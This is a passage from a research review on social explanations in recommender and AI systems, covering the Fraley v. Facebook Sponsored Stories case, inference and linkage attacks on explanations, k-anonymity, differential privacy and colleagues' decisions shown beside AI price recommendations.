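Explanations made no significant difference to people's scores or to how well they felt they understood the system. People got 69 percent of the answers right without an explanation, 75 percent with the sentence, and 70 percent with the sentence and chart. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a gain of six percentage points. The rule mattered more than the explanation. People scored higher with least misery than with approval voting, and felt they understood the additive rule better than approval voting.

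But all participants, including those who got no explanation, saw a table of every friend's ratings and the restaurants the group had already visited. The experiment therefore tested whether a sentence or chart added anything to the table. Waterschoot and Tintarev think the table may have been enough for most people. An app that kept individual ratings private could not use this result to justify leaving out explanations, because its users would have no such table.

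The sentences were also not always accurate. For least misery, participants read that nobody in the group "has a real problem with" the restaurant. But the rule only picks the restaurant whose lowest rating is highest. If every remaining restaurant had at least one rating of 2 or lower, the rule could recommend one that someone disliked, which would make the sentence false. With real friends, the table would show who disliked it.

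### Fitness advice based on social media

People may like seeing a friend's name beside a recommended band but object when an app uses their social network for health advice. Sun, Drivas and colleagues (2023), in *When Recommender Systems Snoop into Social Media, Users Trust them Less*, randomly assigned 341 people to six versions of a system that recommends fitness plans. The system based its recommendations on the preferences of people of similar age, gender and ethnicity, the preferences of people with similar taste in exercise, or the user's own preferences. For each of these, one version used data from the app and another used data from social media.

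Basing recommendations on social media raised privacy concerns and threatened people's sense of identity. Sun explained the threat to identity in a press release, *App users wary of health and fitness recommendations based on social media* (2023), saying people felt that such recommendations undermined their uniqueness. A plan based on what friends do may suggest to users that they are much like their friends.

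Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2025), in *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, summarise the study as showing that people trusted recommendations less when explanations revealed the use of friends' activities. The versions based on friends were unpopular, but so was the version based on fitness content that participants themselves had viewed or liked on social media. More than 96 percent of those who could switch away from it did so. If the groups were equal in size, about 28 people had that option, and all but one took it. So at least part of the objection was to the app using social media data at all.

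The option to switch raised trust because it gave people a greater sense of control and eased their privacy concerns. However, only the person receiving the advice had this option, and it gave no control to friends whose activity might shape the advice.

### Sponsored Stories and *Fraley v. Facebook*

In January 2011, Facebook began selling advertisements called Sponsored Stories. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Suit challenging Facebook's 'like' ads gets judge's OK to proceed* (2011), each showed a friend's name and profile picture with a note that the friend "likes" the advertiser. This is the same explanation ExploreMusic tested, except that a company paid for it.

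Five users, two of them minors, sued Facebook in March 2011. MediaPost's *Facebook's $20 Million 'Sponsored Stories' Settlement Wins Approval* explains that California law requires companies to get permission before they use people's names or images in advertisements, and a parent's permission for minors. The Digital Media Law Project's *Fraley v. Facebook* (2012) follows the case through its early stages. Facebook argued that the users' names had no commercial value. It also argued that the advertisements fell under an exception for newsworthy content, because users are "public figures to their friends".

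These two arguments conflict. In December 2011, Judge Lucy Koh let the main claims go ahead. She held that the exception did not cover commercial uses, and that if users were celebrities to their friends, their names could well have commercial value. She also cited Facebook executives' statements about the importance of friends' referrals, according to IAPP's *Suit survives motion to dismiss* (2012), a news item from an association of privacy professionals.

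The first proposed settlement gave $10 million to charities and research centres, up to $10.3 million to the lawyers and nothing to ordinary users. Judge Richard Seeborg, who had taken over the case, rejected it in August 2012. A year later he approved a revised version with a $20 million fund. According to his order in *Fraley et al v. Facebook, Inc* (Seeborg, 2013), about 150 million people had a potential claim, but so few applied that each could receive $15. The law allowed $750 per violation, but paying that to everyone would have cost more than $112 billion, and Seeborg thought such a judgment would threaten Facebook's existence.

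He estimated that the users could have shown, at most, about $73 million in profits from the alleged misuse. Revenue between January 2011 and August 2012 was over $230 million, according to a Reuters figure repeated in MarTech's *Facebook Settles "Sponsored Stories" Litigation For $20 Million*. The first cheques arrived in November 2016, after an appeals court upheld the settlement, according to a later update to Mirando's (2012) report.

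Facebook also agreed to let users see which of their actions had become Sponsored Stories and to limit repeats. It did not have to ask their permission first. Because the case ended in a settlement, no court decided whether the advertisements had broken the law.

### Permission to be seen and permission to be cited

Facebook's best argument was that users had chosen to press the Like button, knowing that their friends would normally see that they had. A Sponsored Story sometimes showed those friends the same information again, next to other advertising. This argument would have been a good answer to a complaint that friends had learned a secret.

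People who let friends see what they do haven't necessarily agreed to have their activity used to persuade those friends to buy something. Suppose Mara likes a shoe shop's page to get a discount code. Her friend Tom sees this in his feed and ignores it. Three months later, the shop pays to show him "Mara likes this shop" while he is looking for boots. The statement is true and Tom already knew it, but he may now take it as advice from Mara, who has never worn the shop's shoes.

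The law professor Goldman makes this objection in *Facebook "Sponsored Stories" Publicity Rights Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss*, where he calls the Like button "semantically ambiguous" and says the advertisement looks like an endorsement. vLex's *He 'Likes' Me, He 'Likes' Me Not* also notes that people may like a page to get a promotion or to learn about a product. Mara chose to press the button in front of her friends, but the shop and Facebook decided when to show them her Like again and for what purpose.

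Naming friends in an explanation also exposes them to judgment. The ExploreMusic participant who dismissed a rapper was judging the boy from high school as well as the music, and the boy had no chance to explain himself. Another participant worried that showing one artist a friend liked might take it out of the context of the friend's general preferences.

The evidence that most people mind being named is weak. Most ExploreMusic participants were comfortable with the use of their friends' likes, but they were seeing the names, and the researchers did not survey the friends. One participant who objected reasoned that if the application could take her friends' information, it could take and share hers. In the Facebook case, only 6,825 people opted out of the settlement, and more than a third of the objections filed with the court defended Facebook or criticised the lawsuit. Seeborg also doubted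 that users could have shown meaningful harm. However, few people read legal notices about a $10 payment, so the small number of opt-outs is little evidence that users would have agreed to appear in the advertisements.

Seeborg acknowledged that an opt-in system, which asks people before citing them, could have removed the concern about consent entirely. It would also leave fewer names to cite. The ExploreMusic results suggest that this would do a recommender little harm, because an explanation that gave only the total number of Facebook users who liked an artist, without naming anyone, scored within 0.35 points of the most persuasive explanation.

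## What lists of other customers' choices reveal about one customer

Online shops often give a social explanation for a suggestion without naming anyone, under a heading such as "Customers who bought this item also bought". Such a list may combine the choices of thousands or even millions of customers, but it can still reveal what one of them bought. Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues (2011), in *You Might Also Like*, showed that an outsider who knew some of a customer's purchases could work out others by watching how the lists changed.

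The outsider needed only the pages that any visitor could see, not customer records or fake accounts. The known purchases could come from the customer's public reviews, social media posts or a list of favourite books on another site.

### How one purchase changes a list

The lists come from item-to-item collaborative filtering, which compares items by who bought them. One common measure, which also appears in Amazon's original published description of its recommender, is cosine similarity. For simple purchase records it is

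similarity(A, B) = customers who bought both / √(buyers of A × buyers of B)

Suppose a local history book has 20 buyers and a documentary has 25, with 2 customers in common. The similarity between the two items is 2/√500 ≈ 0.089. If one more of the book's buyers buys the documentary, the similarity rises to 3/√(20 × 26) ≈ 0.132, and the documentary may move up many places on the book's list. Two bestsellers with 20,000 and 25,000 buyers, 2,000 of them shared, also have a similarity of 0.089, but one more shared buyer doesn't change that figure to three decimal places.

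A single jump shows only that some owner of the book bought the documentary. But suppose Noor has publicly reviewed the book and four other obscure items, and the documentary rises on all five lists on the same day. Few other people own all five, so Noor is probably the buyer. Calandrino and colleagues' method counts how many of these lists an item has entered or climbed, and infers a purchase when the count passes a threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer inferences, but a larger share of them are correct.

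This differs from guessing what Noor would probably like. The team compared the two approaches on Hunch, a recommendation site that asked its users personal questions and published statistics about the answers. For simulated users, the method got about 74 percent of the hidden answers right, while a statistical prediction from the same data got 34 percent. The method works best on purchases that a recommender would not expect, because one customer's purchase is easier to detect when few others buy the item.

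### How often the inferences were right

| System | What the team knew | What it inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Hunch (personal questions) | 15 answers from each of 5 volunteers | A third of the hidden answers, with no errors |
| LibraryThing (book catalogues) | 200 books owned by each of 3 users | 58 books per user at 50% accuracy, or 6 at 90% |
| Last.fm (music) | The 500 most-played tracks of each of 9 users | For one user, 557 correct tracks at 21% accuracy, or 7 at 70% |
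| Amazon | The items that several hundred active reviewers had reviewed | 290,182 possible purchases, accuracy unknown |
| Simulated shop using Netflix ratings | Half of each customer's history | 4.5% of one month's transactions at 90% accuracy |

The Hunch result is less impressive than it looks. Each volunteer had five hidden answers, so a third of the total is only about eight. Hunch also published the statistical relationship between every pair of answers, which is far more information than a shop's list contains. LibraryThing is more like a shop, but the team chose three unusually active users who added 30 to 40 books a month. Many of the errors on LibraryThing came from public libraries with accounts, whose huge collections included everything the user owned.

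Last.fm updated its lists only once during the experiment, after about four months, so the effect of one listener disappeared among millions of others. On Amazon, the team could confirm an inference only if the customer later reviewed the item. In one of three confirmed cases, a man had reviewed many gay-themed books and films. Another gay-themed film was added to the lists for five items he had reviewed, and its sales rank rose from just under 50,000 to under 20,000 within a day. The team inferred that he had bought it, and he reviewed it within a month. He was evidently happy to make that purchase public, but another customer might not have been. The team confirmed three of its 290,182 inferences, which shows that the method can work on Amazon but doesn't measure how often it does.

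The simulation best shows how well the inference works on a larger scale. It used data from 10,000 Netflix customers and tested how many of the July 2005 film ratings could be inferred for the 1,570 or so with long public histories. At 90 percent accuracy, about 68 of roughly 1,510 ratings were found, so most customers would have had no ratings revealed in a given month. Customers of small sites were at greater risk because each of them has a larger effect on the totals.

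Less accurate inferences can also do harm. Calandrino and colleagues point out that an insurer judging risk, or a prejudiced employer, may act on a suspicion that has an even chance of being wrong.

Recommenders that search for similar people are open to a more direct attack, in which an outsider creates fake accounts that copy the few choices they already know a customer has made. Each fake account's nearest neighbours will be the other fake accounts and the real customer, so anything new in its recommendations comes from that customer's history. Calandrino and colleagues estimate that about eight known items are enough in a dataset with hundreds of thousands of users. An explanation such as "people like you also chose this", shown to a fake account, would then describe the choices of one real person.

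### Explanations that display real records

Case-based explanations do not even have totals to hide behind. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, studied a type that displays the past records with the most influence on a prediction. To measure the influence of a record x on a new case y, the program trains the model again without x:

influence of x on y = error on y without x − error on y with x

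The explanation then shows the one, five or ten records with the largest influence, whether positive or negative.

The researchers tested whether such explanations reveal who is in the training data. Being in the data can itself be sensitive. One of their datasets covered diabetes patients at US hospitals, so anyone in it has diabetes. Someone who already knows a patient's details enters those details as a new case. If the patient's own record comes back among the most influential ones, the patient is in the data.

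| Group | Share of the data | Exposed when 1 record is shown | Exposed when 5 are shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hospital patients | 100% | 33% | 63% |
| Patients aged 0 to 10 | 0.2% | 61% | 100% |
| Patients aged 10 to 20 | 0.7% | 23% | 62% |
| Asian American patients | 0.6% | 33% | 70% |
| Everyone in the census data | 100% | 10% | 21% |
| People aged 10 to 20 | 5% | 0% | 1% |
| Black people | 10% | 9% | 16% |
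| Asian and Pacific Islander people | 3% | 21% | 40% |

The 100 percent figure for young children comes from very few records. Each training set had 2,000 patients, so it contained about four children aged 10 or under, and the researchers ran the experiment ten times. They call their findings preliminary.

Small groups were often more exposed, but the young people in the census data were hardly exposed at all. The model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. Only 3 of the 2,510 people under 20 did, and none of the three was in a training set. Every young person in training therefore had the same outcome, so removing one of them did not change what the model learned. By contrast, few other records help a model predict an unusual patient's outcome, so removing that patient's record changes the prediction a lot. People are exposed when other records cannot replace theirs, which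 is more common in small groups but does not follow from group size alone.

On the same two sources of data, Shokri and colleagues' attacks did no better than guessing against explanations that list factors instead of records. However, they tested those explanations on neural networks and the record-based ones on a simpler model. Displayed records also let an outsider recover other records, as well as check whether a known person was in the training set. Entering each displayed record as a new case brought up further records, and in the hospital data a chain of such queries could often reach more than a tenth of the training set.

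Nearest neighbours are even easier to exploit, because the nearest neighbour of anyone in a dataset is their own record, at a distance of zero. In *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy*, Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues (2026) asked for a person's neighbours in heart disease and census data, and could tell with 100 percent accuracy whether that person was included. They had removed duplicate records first, but in a real customer file the match might belong to someone else with identical details.

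A designer can prevent this test by leaving out exact matches, but the other neighbours are still real records, which anyone can collect by entering invented profiles. Müssener and colleagues collected counterfactuals drawn from real records this way and recovered training data in every experiment. They missed people whose details were too far from those of people with the opposite outcome to ever serve as a counterfactual, so borderline cases were more likely to be exposed than clear ones.

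### Recognising the person in the explanation

An outsider generally has to know a person's details already to test whether that person is in a dataset. Linking a displayed record to a person takes less knowledge and can reveal more. Suppose a bank tells a refused applicant that it approved a 58-year-old vet from the same village with an income of 41,000 and debts of 14,000. The bank has removed the vet's name, but the applicant knows only one vet of that age in the village, and so learns how much she owes.

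Goethals, Sörensen and Martens named this the explanation linkage attack in *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations* (2022). It can happen when a system picks its counterfactuals from real records. The applicant's privacy is also at risk, because searching for similar people requires the applicant's own details. *Private Counterfactual Retrieval* (2024) addresses this second risk.

Research since then has concentrated on other attacks. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations and treated linkage only as a related problem. Müssener and colleagues also left it out. There is therefore little evidence on how often people recognise one another in explanations, even though an ordinary applicant could carry out this attack by accident.

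Oksuz and colleagues also point out that the recipient of an explanation may post it online, or someone may steal it from storage. Checking the identity of everyone who requests an explanation prevents neither. The vet faces the same problem, and unlike the Facebook users whose friends saw their Likes, she chose to show these facts only to the bank.

### Minimum group sizes and k-anonymity

Even if the bank stops showing individual records and reports only proportions for groups of at least ten, changes in those proportions can reveal one person's result. Suppose it counts everyone within a certain distance of an applicant and reports that it approved 7 of 10 similar people. The next day, the same query returns 7 of 11. If nobody has left the group and no earlier decision has changed, the bank refused the one person who joined. Anyone who knows who applied that day can then work out that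 person's result.

Both groups met the minimum size. That rule protects a single report, but here, as with the "also bought" lists, the information comes from the difference between two reports.

Waiting to update the count until several people have joined would help. If 7 of 10 becomes 10 of 15, the bank approved three of the five newcomers, and an observer can't tell which three. Calandrino and colleagues suggest a similar approach for rare items, with a shop updating their lists only a few times a year. The lists would then be slow to reflect a sudden change in demand. Waiting doesn't hide the newcomers' outcomes if they are all the same. If 7 of 10 becomes 7 of 15, an observer can tell that the bank refused all five.

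For displayed cases, the usual remedy is k-anonymity, which requires that the identifying details in every published record fit at least k people. With k = 5, the vet might be described as "a professional aged 50 to 60 in this county", if at least four other people in the data fit that description. Her neighbour can then no longer tell whose debts the explanation describes. However, if everyone who fits the description has debts of about 14,000, the neighbour still learns roughly how much she owes.

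Larger groups give better protection. *Multi-Objective Optimization-Based Anonymization of Structured Data for Machine Learning Application* (2025) tested a method that clusters similar people before publishing a dataset. In German credit records, 698 to 959 people were open to linkage at first, depending on the threshold. The number fell to zero with few, large clusters and suitable settings, but the risk rose again as the clusters became smaller.

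Goethals and colleagues applied k-anonymity only to the explanations and found that this gave better explanations than anonymising the whole dataset. But making a case vaguer can also make it wrong. Suppose the vet's exact figures become an income of 40,000 to 50,000 and debts of 10,000 to 15,000. The bank may still refuse an applicant with an income of 40,000 and debts of 15,000, because it approves only some of the combinations in those ranges. Goethals and colleagues therefore propose a measure called pureness to check whether anonymised counterfactuals are still valid.

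*Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) required each counterfactual to fit just two people. This usually protected sensitive details better but greatly reduced the share of explanations that were still valid.

### Averaged and synthetic cases

Showing an average instead of a real case can still reveal one customer's data, as a proportion can. If the average income of ten approved applicants is 42,000, and an eleventh raises it to 43,000, the eleventh earns 11 × 43,000 − 10 × 42,000 = 53,000. The average may also describe an applicant whom the bank would refuse, for instance if the bank accepts high debts only from people with high incomes.

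The bank could also have a computer invent a similar applicant. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (Babaei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares invented cases with real ones. It considers a hypothetical outsider who tries to work out who was in the training data. The outsider has gathered counterfactuals from many users and has a small sample of similar data, but cannot query the model.

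The main measure is the chance that the attack gives a higher score to a random person in the training data than to a random person outside it. Guessing would give 0.5. On two large sets of census data, the chance was between 0.505 and 0.514 for all four ways of producing counterfactuals. It was higher on Compas, a set of 6,172 records used to predict reoffending. There, it was 0.624 when the program displayed real records and highest, at 0.694, when it displayed invented cases calculated with the method that Wachter and colleagues proposed.

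Babaei and colleagues conclude that more realistic counterfactuals leak more. Their home-equity loan data fit this conclusion, with real records scoring 0.534 and Wachter's method 0.495, but the Compas result does not. A safer conclusion is that inventing a case does not guarantee privacy and that small datasets are riskier than large ones.

Although the averages are low, a few people can still be badly exposed. With real home-equity records, the attack correctly identified 4.7 percent of the people in the training data while wrongly flagging only 1 percent of those outside it. Even when the score is near 0.5, a neighbour who sees someone's actual record on the screen may recognise them without any statistics.

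An invented case is also less useful to an applicant who suspects unfair treatment. It shows only what the model would do, so the applicant can't use it as evidence that the bank approved someone similar.

### Differential privacy

The protections described so far depend on what an observer already knows, and differential privacy aims to remove that weakness. It requires a system to add randomness so that no single person's data can change the chance of any result by more than a fixed factor. For every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and every set of possible results S, the system M must satisfy

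Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε means stronger protection. With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7.

Any one applicant changes the number of approvals by at most one, so the bank can meet the condition for that number by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. This noise has an average of zero and a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 1.4 people when ε = 1. That is 14 percentage points of the approval rate in a group of 10 and 0.14 percentage points in a group of 1,000.

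In the earlier example, an observer sees the group grow from 10 to 11 and wants to know whether the bank approved the newcomer. Without noise, the observer can tell from the new count, 7 of 11. With noise, an observer who thought the chances were even can become at most 73 percent sure after seeing the new report. The observer still knows that somebody joined, unless the bank also disguises the size of the group.

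But the noise is larger than three people about 5 percent of the time, so a true figure of 7 out of 10 could easily appear as anything from 4 to 10. An applicant learns very little from that. In a group of 1,000, the same noise would hardly matter.

Repeated reports weaken the protection. If the bank drew new noise every time, an observer could repeat the same question and average out the noise. The bank can prevent this by reusing its answer to an identical question, but the vet may be among the neighbours of many different applicants, and each of their reports reveals a little more about her. Because the values of ε add up, the bank would have to use ε = 0.05 for each of 20 reports to keep her total at 1, which raises the standard deviation to 28 people. That much noise makes a report useless for a group of 10, though it amounts to 2.8 percentage points for a group of 1,000.

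Displaying the nearest real record cannot meet the condition. If the vet's exact record appears whenever she is in the data and could not appear otherwise, no finite factor can bound how much more likely it is to appear when she is included.

*Dealing with Linkage Attacks using Differential Privacy* (2024), a blog post, quotes a well-known claim that differential privacy automatically neutralises linkage attacks, whatever other data an observer has, and argues that the claim needs qualification. Differential privacy limits only what an observer can learn from a person's own record, so it doesn't prevent inferences drawn from similar people. If a bank refused 990 of 1,000 similar applicants, an observer can be fairly sure that it refused any particular one, even if noise changes the count by a few people.

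According to Oksuz and colleagues, Ezzeddine and co-authors found that counterfactual explanations raised the accuracy of an attack on brain-wave data from 58 to 77 percent. Differential privacy reduced the leakage but made the results less useful. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no defence works equally well against every attack.

A shop with "also bought" lists has a harder problem, because it publishes a list for every item and keeps updating it. In 2011, Calandrino and colleagues considered building a differentially private recommender of this kind an unsolved problem. *You Might Also Like* (2011), a summary of the work from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, says that existing privacy technologies could not guarantee both acceptable recommendations and privacy.

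### Why rare people get the worst of both

All of these defences work better in large groups, but a larger group includes people less like the applicant. The closest comparators, which are the most informative, are therefore the hardest to protect. If a bank measures similarity by income and debt alone, and its customers are spread evenly, going from the nearest 10 people to the nearest 1,000 means accepting differences from the applicant up to ten times as large. The noise falls from 14 percentage points to 0.14, but the figure now covers many people whom the applicant would not regard as similar.

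A bank may have 1,000 customers whose records nearly match those of a salaried employee in a large city, so it can give that employee an accurate figure with little risk to anyone's privacy. It may have only three who closely match a self-employed beekeeper. The bank can then show those three and expose them, add so much noise that the answer is useless, or report on 1,000 people with ordinary jobs, who are less similar to the beekeeper.

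Shokri and colleagues raise the same concern about minorities, who either face a higher risk of having their data revealed or receive poor explanations. Letting people opt out doesn't remove the conflict. If the village vet withdraws her record, she is safer, but the next vet who applies can no longer be shown the past customer most like him.

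## Colleagues' past decisions shown beside an AI price recommendation

Colleagues usually know each other's names and jobs, so a social explanation at work can include details that a shop or a bank would have to hide. *Expanding Explainability* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2021) proposes that workplace AI systems should show who received earlier recommendations, what they did with them, when, and why, an approach it calls social transparency. The paper is the fullest statement of the idea that people can understand an AI system through other users' experiences of it. The four questions came from workshops with 21 people from eight technology companies, who sketched screens for AI tools in sales, hiring, healthcare and cybersecurity.

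The main example is a pricing tool that recommends a price of $100 to a salesperson who wants to sell security software to Scout Inc. The top of the screen lists the factors behind the price, such as sales targets and the cost of the product. Below that, a summary shows how many teammates received the recommendation and how many sold at that price. The screen then shows three earlier decisions, each with a colleague's name, photo and job title, whether they accepted the tool's price, whether they made the sale, the date, and a comment with their reasons.

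Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainable AI Reloaded*, retell the story with a seller called Aziz, who sees only the list of factors, bids the recommended price and loses the client. The fuller screen would have shown him that more than 65 percent of his peers had rejected the tool's price, and that Jess, a director, had sold at a loss because of budget cuts during the Covid pandemic.

### How prices and confidence changed

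Ehsan and colleagues interviewed 29 people from six companies by video, for about an hour each. All of them had used, designed or developed AI systems. Only eight or nine worked in sales (the paper's text and participant table give different counts), and most of the others worked in cybersecurity or healthcare.

The tool was a mock-up, and participants played the salesperson. The interviewer first revealed the recommendation and its factors, and asked for a price and a confidence rating from 1 to 10. The interviewer then revealed the summary and the three colleagues' decisions one by one, and asked for the price and confidence rating again.

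| | Before seeing colleagues' decisions | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average price | $110.70 | $73.80 |
| Standard deviation of prices | $57.20 | $15.80 |
| Average confidence | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Standard deviation of confidence | 1.7 | 0.9 |

Of the 29 participants, 26 lowered their price and 24 became more confident. Ehsan and colleagues think seeing their coworkers' records helped participants set prices more cautiously. The study had no control group, so some of the change may have come from having a second chance to think. But that alone seems unlikely to explain why nearly everyone lowered their price.

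The results don't show that $74 was a better price than $111. Scout Inc. was fictional, so nobody could find out whether it would have paid $100. The researchers also chose what the three colleagues had done, and comments from three people who had insisted on the full price would probably have had the opposite effect. The prices became much more alike because everyone had read the same comments. Misleading comments could also have made the prices more alike and raised confidence.

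The paper describes its findings as "formative instead of evaluative", meaning they should guide further design work. Ehsan and Riedl later cite the interviews as evidence that the four answers helped people calibrate their trust in the AI. That claim is too strong, because well-calibrated trust means relying on a tool more when it is right than when it is wrong, and an invented sale has no correct price to check the AI's recommendation against.

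### What users can learn from colleagues

The interviews are more useful as a guide to what people would look for in such records. Ehsan and colleagues sort the answers into three levels of context: technical, decision-making and organisational.

At the technical level, users can see what the AI recommended in the past and how people reacted. After seeing this, several participants trusted the tool less and themselves more. Trust could also rise, since some said they would be more willing to accept a recommendation if a senior colleague had done so.

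At the decision-making level, users learn about circumstances missing from the tool's data, such as a client's budget problems. Ehsan and colleagues call this "crew knowledge", the informal knowledge people pick up from co-workers. Earlier decisions also gave users some protection from blame. Employers required many of them to use AI systems, and contesting a recommendation could mean time-consuming reports and reviews. A security analyst said that knowing one other person had done something similar "distributes the risk".

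At the organisational level, the records show what a company permits and whom to ask for help. Participants concluded from Jess's discount that the company valued its relationship with the client and that they might be allowed to sell below cost too. Others thought the comments would be useful in an audit or after a cyberattack.

Participants also ranked the four questions. What colleagues did had the best average rank (1.90), followed by why they did it (1.97), who did it (3.03) and when (3.10). The date still matters for interpreting the reasons, because a discount that made sense during a pandemic may be a poor guide a year later.

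### Colleagues' choices and the tool's reasons

These records describe how people responded to the tool. They don't show how the tool treated those people or explain why it recommended $100. If Jess cut the price because of something the tool had no data on, her reason cannot have affected the recommendation.

Ehsan and colleagues define an explanation broadly, as an answer to a why-question. A seller may well ask "why should I trust this price?", and the seller's own colleagues can help answer that. But someone who reads Jess's comment next to the list of factors could mistake her reasoning for the tool's. The paper suggests that designers may want to keep the two separate, so that users know which they are trusting.

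Unlike applicants A and B in the loan case, whom the bank had made decisions about, Jess is a user who could overrule the tool. The decision subject here is the client, who doesn't see the screen. Checking whether the tool treats similar clients alike would require the prices it recommended for each of them, before any salesperson changed them.

Colleagues' decisions are also a weak measure of how well the tool performs. Suppose the software costs $60 to supply and ten sellers each receive a recommendation of $100. Seven cut the price to $70 and all make the sale. Three keep to $100, and two of them make the sale. The screen would show that 70 percent of sellers rejected the recommendation and that every discount led to a sale. Yet the sellers who discounted earned a profit of $10 per client, while those who kept to $100 earned an average of about $27, counting the lost sale. Nobody knows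 how many of the seven clients would have paid the full price.

A working system would also need a similarity measure to pick the three decisions from hundreds. It could match decisions by client, product or company size, and each rule might bring up different prices. Ehsan and colleagues suggest letting users define similarity or choose the examples themselves. That would suit a seller who knows the client well, but a seller desperate to close a deal could pick three discounts as justification.

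### Copying colleagues' mistakes

Participants worried that people would follow the majority, a senior colleague or a friend. One thought groupthink and cherry-picking would be especially serious in hiring. The danger grows over time because every copied decision is added to the record that the next person sees.

Suppose a series of sellers must each decide whether to accept the same recommendation, and each would be right 70 percent of the time when judging alone. If the first two wrongly reject it, the third has good reason to do the same even if their own judgment favours accepting, because two opinions outweigh one. The fourth seller faces the same choice, and so does everyone after that. If the first two disagree, their decisions cancel out and the third seller starts afresh. The chance that the group settles on the wrong answer is therefore

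0.3² / (0.3² + 0.7²) = 0.09 / 0.58 ≈ 16%

If 100 sellers judged independently, the majority would almost never be wrong. If they copied one another, the screen might show that all 100 rejected the price, although only the first two decisions carried any information. Comments could reveal the copying if sellers wrote that they had followed Jess, but a count of decisions could not. A company could also ask sellers to enter their own price before they see anyone else's.

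Real people do copy others' ratings, but sometimes only the positive ones. *Social Influence Bias* reports a large randomised experiment on a social news website, where an artificial positive rating made further positive ratings 32 percent more likely and raised final ratings by an average of 25 percent. Users tended to correct artificial negative ratings. If sellers behaved like this, undeserved approval of a price would spread further than undeserved criticism. But sellers may behave differently, because they risk losing a client and people voting on a news site don't.

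*Guidance Source Matters* (2025) cites information security research in which uncertain users imitated others, and the imitation affected their choices more than their own assessments did. One motive may be fear of regret. In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) asked people in the UK to imagine being a new employee at a consulting firm who could consult either an AI tool or a senior analyst. The employee saw which option colleagues or a manager normally used, then produced a report that disappointed the client. People reported more regret when the employee had gone against the usual practice, and it made no significant difference whether colleagues or the manager had set it. Kornowicz and colleagues conclude that avoiding regret drives imitation, but their experiment measured only regret, because the story had already made the choice for the participants.

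### Experiments with other people's answers

The pricing interviews couldn't test whether other people's decisions help users judge when an AI is right. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested this in *Does More Advice Help?*, using a task with correct answers. In their first experiment, 428 people judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI that was right on 15 of them. Some also saw an answer from another worker, who had judged the review without seeing the AI's advice.

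People who saw these answers followed the AI less often when it was wrong, but also when it was right. The two effects largely cancelled out, and accuracy did not change significantly. A peer who disagreed with the AI made people less likely to follow it, whether or not it was right, but a peer who agreed did not make them more likely to follow it. People shown the peers who most often disagreed with the AI were also more confident in their correct answers than people shown no peers.

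In a second experiment, 516 people saw the same kind of answers, labelled as coming from either a peer or another AI. The label made no significant difference, so people were responding to the disagreement rather than to a human source. In two of the four versions with second opinions, accuracy was significantly lower than without them.

In a third experiment, some of the 336 participants could request a peer's answer. Those who did so at least once followed the AI's wrong advice less often without rejecting more of its correct advice, but only when the peers usually agreed with the AI. This supports a suggestion from a participant in Ehsan and colleagues' study that colleagues' decisions should be available but not always on the screen.

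The peers in these experiments were not necessarily good advisers. Those who disagreed with the AI most often matched it on only 30 percent of the reviews. Since the AI was wrong on 25 percent, these peers can't have been right on more than 55 percent, even if they caught all its errors. The peers also gave no reasons, so Lu and colleagues tested the effect of showing users other people's decisions without comments that might have helped them judge when to ignore those decisions.

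Alsobay's MIT thesis, *The Effect of Social Information on Reliance and Efficacy in AI-assisted Prediction*, tested both a summary of peers' decisions and direct conversations with peers. On average, neither changed how much people trusted the algorithm, although both altered how feedback and model explanations affected that trust. Neither had a detectable effect on how well people used the algorithm's advice. The conversations let people exchange reasons, so this result is some evidence against the idea that adding peers' reasons would be enough to improve how people use the advice. But the participants were doing a prediction task for a study, so they couldn't share what they had learned from years of dealing with a client.

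### What it costs the colleagues on the screen

Ehsan and colleagues' participants disagreed about how much they would want to reveal about themselves. Most salespeople welcomed full visibility, while many people from healthcare and government services objected to names and photos. Some feared that employers would force staff to share sensitive information about their performance, and the analyst who liked the idea of traceable decisions warned that some organisations would use them for surveillance. *Through the Looking-Glass* (2024) notes that users of workplace AI knowledge systems see one another, and themselves, through the system. It recommends that such systems make clear how they may influence people's behaviour over time.

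Even without names, everyone in a sales team could probably guess which director sold at a loss. Removing names would also remove much of the benefit, since a new employee couldn't call the director to ask what happened. The comments can expose clients too, and participants pointed out that revealing proprietary details could lead to a lawsuit.

People may also act differently when others can see their decisions. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers to categorise images with AI recommendations. An evaluator's feedback helped decide who would be invited back at double the pay. Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5 percent of cases when the evaluator could see only their accuracy. When the evaluator could also see how often they switched, that rate fell to 26.2 percent and their accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 percent. All the workers knew that the evaluator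 had instructions to look for whoever would be most accurate in another session of the same task.

The workers mainly feared that relying on AI would make them look unsure of their own judgment. This fear had some basis, because when Almog later had rehired workers rate one another, accepting three more AI recommendations lowered a person's rating slightly more than giving one wrong answer did.

The audience in this experiment was an evaluator, and an audience of colleagues may have less influence. But if sellers reject recommendations partly to look independent, their rejections will appear on the next seller's screen as evidence against the tool.

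Someone also has to write the comments, which mostly benefit whoever reads them later. A participant who worked with oncologists said it was hard to get such busy people to give feedback to a system. If many people contribute, users will have too much to read, which is a serious problem in a hospital. Summaries would save time, but they could drop the detail that made a comment useful. If the AI has been updated, colleagues may have been commenting on an earlier version.

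### Language models and a fifth question

Ehsan and Riedl argue that social transparency suits large language models because it doesn't require access to a model's inner workings. A company that uses a chatbot through the internet can't inspect the model, but it can record which answers its employees accepted and why. These records would help most with recurring tasks, since a colleague's experience with one contract or summary may be of little use for the next.

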